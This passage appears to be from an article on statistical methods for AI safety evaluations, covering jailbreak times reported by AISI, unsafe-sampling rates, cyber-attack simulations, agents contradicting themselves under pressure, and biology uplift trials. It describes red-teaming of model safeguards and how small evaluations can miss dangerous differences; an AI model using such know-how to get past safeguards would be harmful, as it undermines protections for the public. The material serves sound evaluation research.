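*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, the study in which agents can take a small payoff immediately or wait for a larger one, has far more data, with 84,540 runs of up to 20 steps each across eight models and 64 conditions. Agents took the small payoff early in 17.6% of runs, including 6.2% at the first step. At each step, the odds of taking it were 8.65 times as high for agents told to play a child as for those told to play an adult.

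Showing agents what other agents were doing made almost no difference. The odds ratio was 0.99 with a p-value of 0.51, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.96 to 1.02. Like GPT-5.1's result for Hindi, this result is not significant, but unlike that one, it rules out any sizable effect. The real interval may be somewhat wider, because agents that can see each other's choices are not independent.

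The paper gives a median of about 17 steps for the agents that gave in. That conflicts with its restricted mean of 16.5 steps over all runs, because with that mean those agents could have lasted only about five steps on average. The figure of 17 is probably an average over the experimental conditions.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies the log-rank test to the number of turns before a model under pressure contradicts itself. The median was about 4 turns in conversations where the model's answers drifted most and roughly 8 where they drifted least (p < 0.001). But the researchers grouped the conversations by drift that occurred during them, so the result shows that drift is a warning sign of failure and doesn't compare the safety of two systems.

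### One time for each system

AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report compared the safeguards of two models released six months apart. AISI's experts looked for a universal jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards that works for many harmful requests. Finding one took them 10 minutes for the first model and over 7 hours for the second. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement".

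With one time per model, a rank-sum test always gives a p-value of 1. A smaller p-value requires an assumption about how much such times vary. Suppose they are exponential and the two models are equally hard to attack. By the earlier formula for exponential times, the chance that the second time is more than r times the first is

1/(1 + r).

Either system could have taken longer, so the two-sided p-value is 2/(1 + r), where r is the longer time divided by the shorter. For 7 hours against 10 minutes, r is 42 and the p-value is 2/43, or about 0.047.

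This is significant at the 5% level, but only just, and another assumption can change the result. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher, gives two more pairs of approximate times:

| Times to defeat the safeguards | Ratio | p-value if exponential | If log-normal, log-spread 1 | If log-normal, log-spread 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes and 7 hours (models released six months apart) | 42 | 0.047 | 0.008 | 0.19 |
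| 10 minutes and 5 hours (one model, two kinds of request) | 30 | 0.065 | 0.016 | 0.23 |
| 30 minutes and 5 hours (models from two providers) | 10 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

A single pair of times can't show which column is right, because it doesn't show how much the time would vary if the experts started again. Even under the exponential assumption, the "40-fold" figure is very imprecise, with a 95% interval for the true ratio of about 1.1 to 1,600.

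Other evidence also suggests that the second model was harder to attack. The experts defeated the first with a publicly known method, but had to develop a new one for the second. AISI also says several companies had added new layers of protection. But the difference may be due as much to which companies' models AISI compared as to the six months between them, since models from different providers also differ widely. Davies calls time to attack "a pretty rough metric", and AISI stresses that progress has been uneven.

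Similar times are even weaker evidence. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. Comparing six hours with seven gives a p-value of 0.92, assuming exponentially distributed times, but the safeguards could differ greatly in strength.

A proper comparison might not take many more attempts. If the true ratio is 40 and the times are exponentially distributed, four independent attempts per model give the rank-sum test about 82% power. Each attempt would have to come from a different expert or team, because those who have already found a way in can't search for it from scratch. They should also all start with the same knowledge of published methods.

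### No detected difference is not evidence of safety

Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model is no faster at a dangerous task than an old one already in use. A rank-sum test that finds no difference doesn't show this. The fewer runs the evaluator does, the more likely the test is to miss a real difference, so a careless evaluation with few runs would make the new model look safest.

The problem is worst when failures are rare. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) concerns the number of responses a model gives before its first unsafe one. The researchers note that the chance of an unsafe response may be as low as one in a million, while an evaluator might sample ten responses per prompt. If one model's chance is one in a million and another's is one in ten thousand, ten responses from each will almost always be harmless, although the second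 model's chance is a hundred times higher. Ten harmless responses rule out only an unsafe rate above 26%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in ten thousand takes about 30,000 responses, all harmless.

A non-inferiority test, a method from medical research, makes the evaluator demonstrate similarity. The null hypothesis is that the new model is worse by at least a stated margin, and the evaluator must collect enough data to reject it. For times to a dangerous success, "worse" means faster. With a margin of 0.65 on the win probability, the test works like this:

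1. Before the first run, decide that the new model is acceptable if it is faster than the old one in less than 65% of pairs.
2. Run both models and calculate the new model's win probability and its standard error, as in the Brunner-Munzel test.
3. Add 1.645 standard errors to get a one-sided 95% upper limit.
4. If the upper limit is below 0.65, conclude that the new model is not faster by more than the margin. Otherwise, draw no conclusion.

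The number of runs comes from Noether's formula, with 1.645 in place of 1.96 because the test is one-sided. If the models are in fact equally fast, 80% power takes

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² / (6 × 0.15²) ≈ 46 runs of each model.

With 46 runs of each model, the standard error is about 0.06, so the new model passes if its observed win probability is at most about 0.55. With ten runs of each, the observed win probability would have to be 0.43 or less, which would happen less than a third of the time if the two models were equally fast.

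If the new model is slightly faster, with a win probability of 0.55, the evaluator needs about 103 runs of each model to show that it is within the margin. A stricter margin also requires more runs. At a log-spread of 1, a win probability of 0.65 corresponds to a ratio of medians of 1.7. Ruling out a ratio of 1.25 takes about 260 runs of each model, even if the models are equally fast.

The evaluator has to choose the margin by judging harm, because no statistical rule can set it. A margin on the win probability can also mislead when most runs fail, because failed runs tie for last place. If the old model never succeeds and the new one succeeds in 29% of its runs, the new model's win probability is only 0.645. With enough runs, the new model would pass, even though it can do something dangerous that the old one couldn't. When successes are rare, the evaluator should set the margin on the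 success rate instead. If both true rates are 30%, ruling out an increase of 10 percentage points takes about 260 runs of each model.

In AISI's simulation, GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint each finished in 3 of 10 attempts. The 95% interval for the difference in their completion rates extends nearly 40 percentage points in either direction, so the identical counts don't show that the two models are equally capable.

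### When one fast success does the harm

The median describes a typical run, but an attacker may need only one success. Suppose systems E and F from the section on heavy tails are trying to break into a network. Both have a median time of 60 minutes, but their log-spreads are 0.5 and 1.5. Neither tends to finish first, so they would pass the non-inferiority test above. But if the defenders notice an intrusion and respond after 15 minutes, E succeeds in time in 0.3% of its runs and F in 18%.

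The gap grows when an attacker can start several runs at once. If the chance of success by time t is F(t), the chance that at least one of N independent runs succeeds by then is

1 − (1 − F(t))^N.

With ten runs, that is about 3% for E and 86% for F.

An evaluator who is worried about fast successes should therefore base a short time budget on the threat, such as the defenders' response time, and compare the shares of runs that succeed within it. Detecting the difference between 0.3% and 18% takes about 41 runs of each system. Each run lasts at most 15 minutes, so the total is at most about 20 hours. If both systems rarely succeed that quickly, the evaluator needs many more runs. For example, distinguishing 1% from 3% takes about 770 runs of each system.

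Comparing only the fastest run of each system unfairly favors the system with more runs, because the fastest of 15 runs will usually be faster than the fastest of five even if the systems are identical. The upper edge of AISI's bands has the same problem because it shows the best attempt so far.

Speed matters less when nothing stops a slow attacker. AISI's simulations have no active defenders, so a run that succeeds after 90 million tokens counts the same as one that succeeds after 20 million. If money is the attacker's main limit, the cost per success is more informative than the median or the share of fast successes.

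### Trials of human uplift

A human-uplift trial tests whether access to an AI model helps people do something dangerous. In a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues (February 2026), 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks, some with language models and some with only the internet. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

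If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages correspond to four and five successes, respectively. Nine successes are far too few to compare how quickly people finished. By Schoenfeld's formula, a comparison with that many can reliably detect only a hazard ratio of about 6.5 or larger. Detecting a ratio of 2 would take 65 successes, which at these rates would require about 1,100 novices.

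The completion rates also don't rule out that the models helped. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.2 to 3, so access to a model could have cut the odds of completion to a fifth or tripled them.

An easier outcome gives more successes and a clearer result. AISI measured whether novices could write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, and found that those using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of those using only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). But writing a feasible protocol falls far short of carrying out the work. A laboratory trial could compare times on each task, where more people succeed, just as AISI's curves show progress through an attack that most models never finish.
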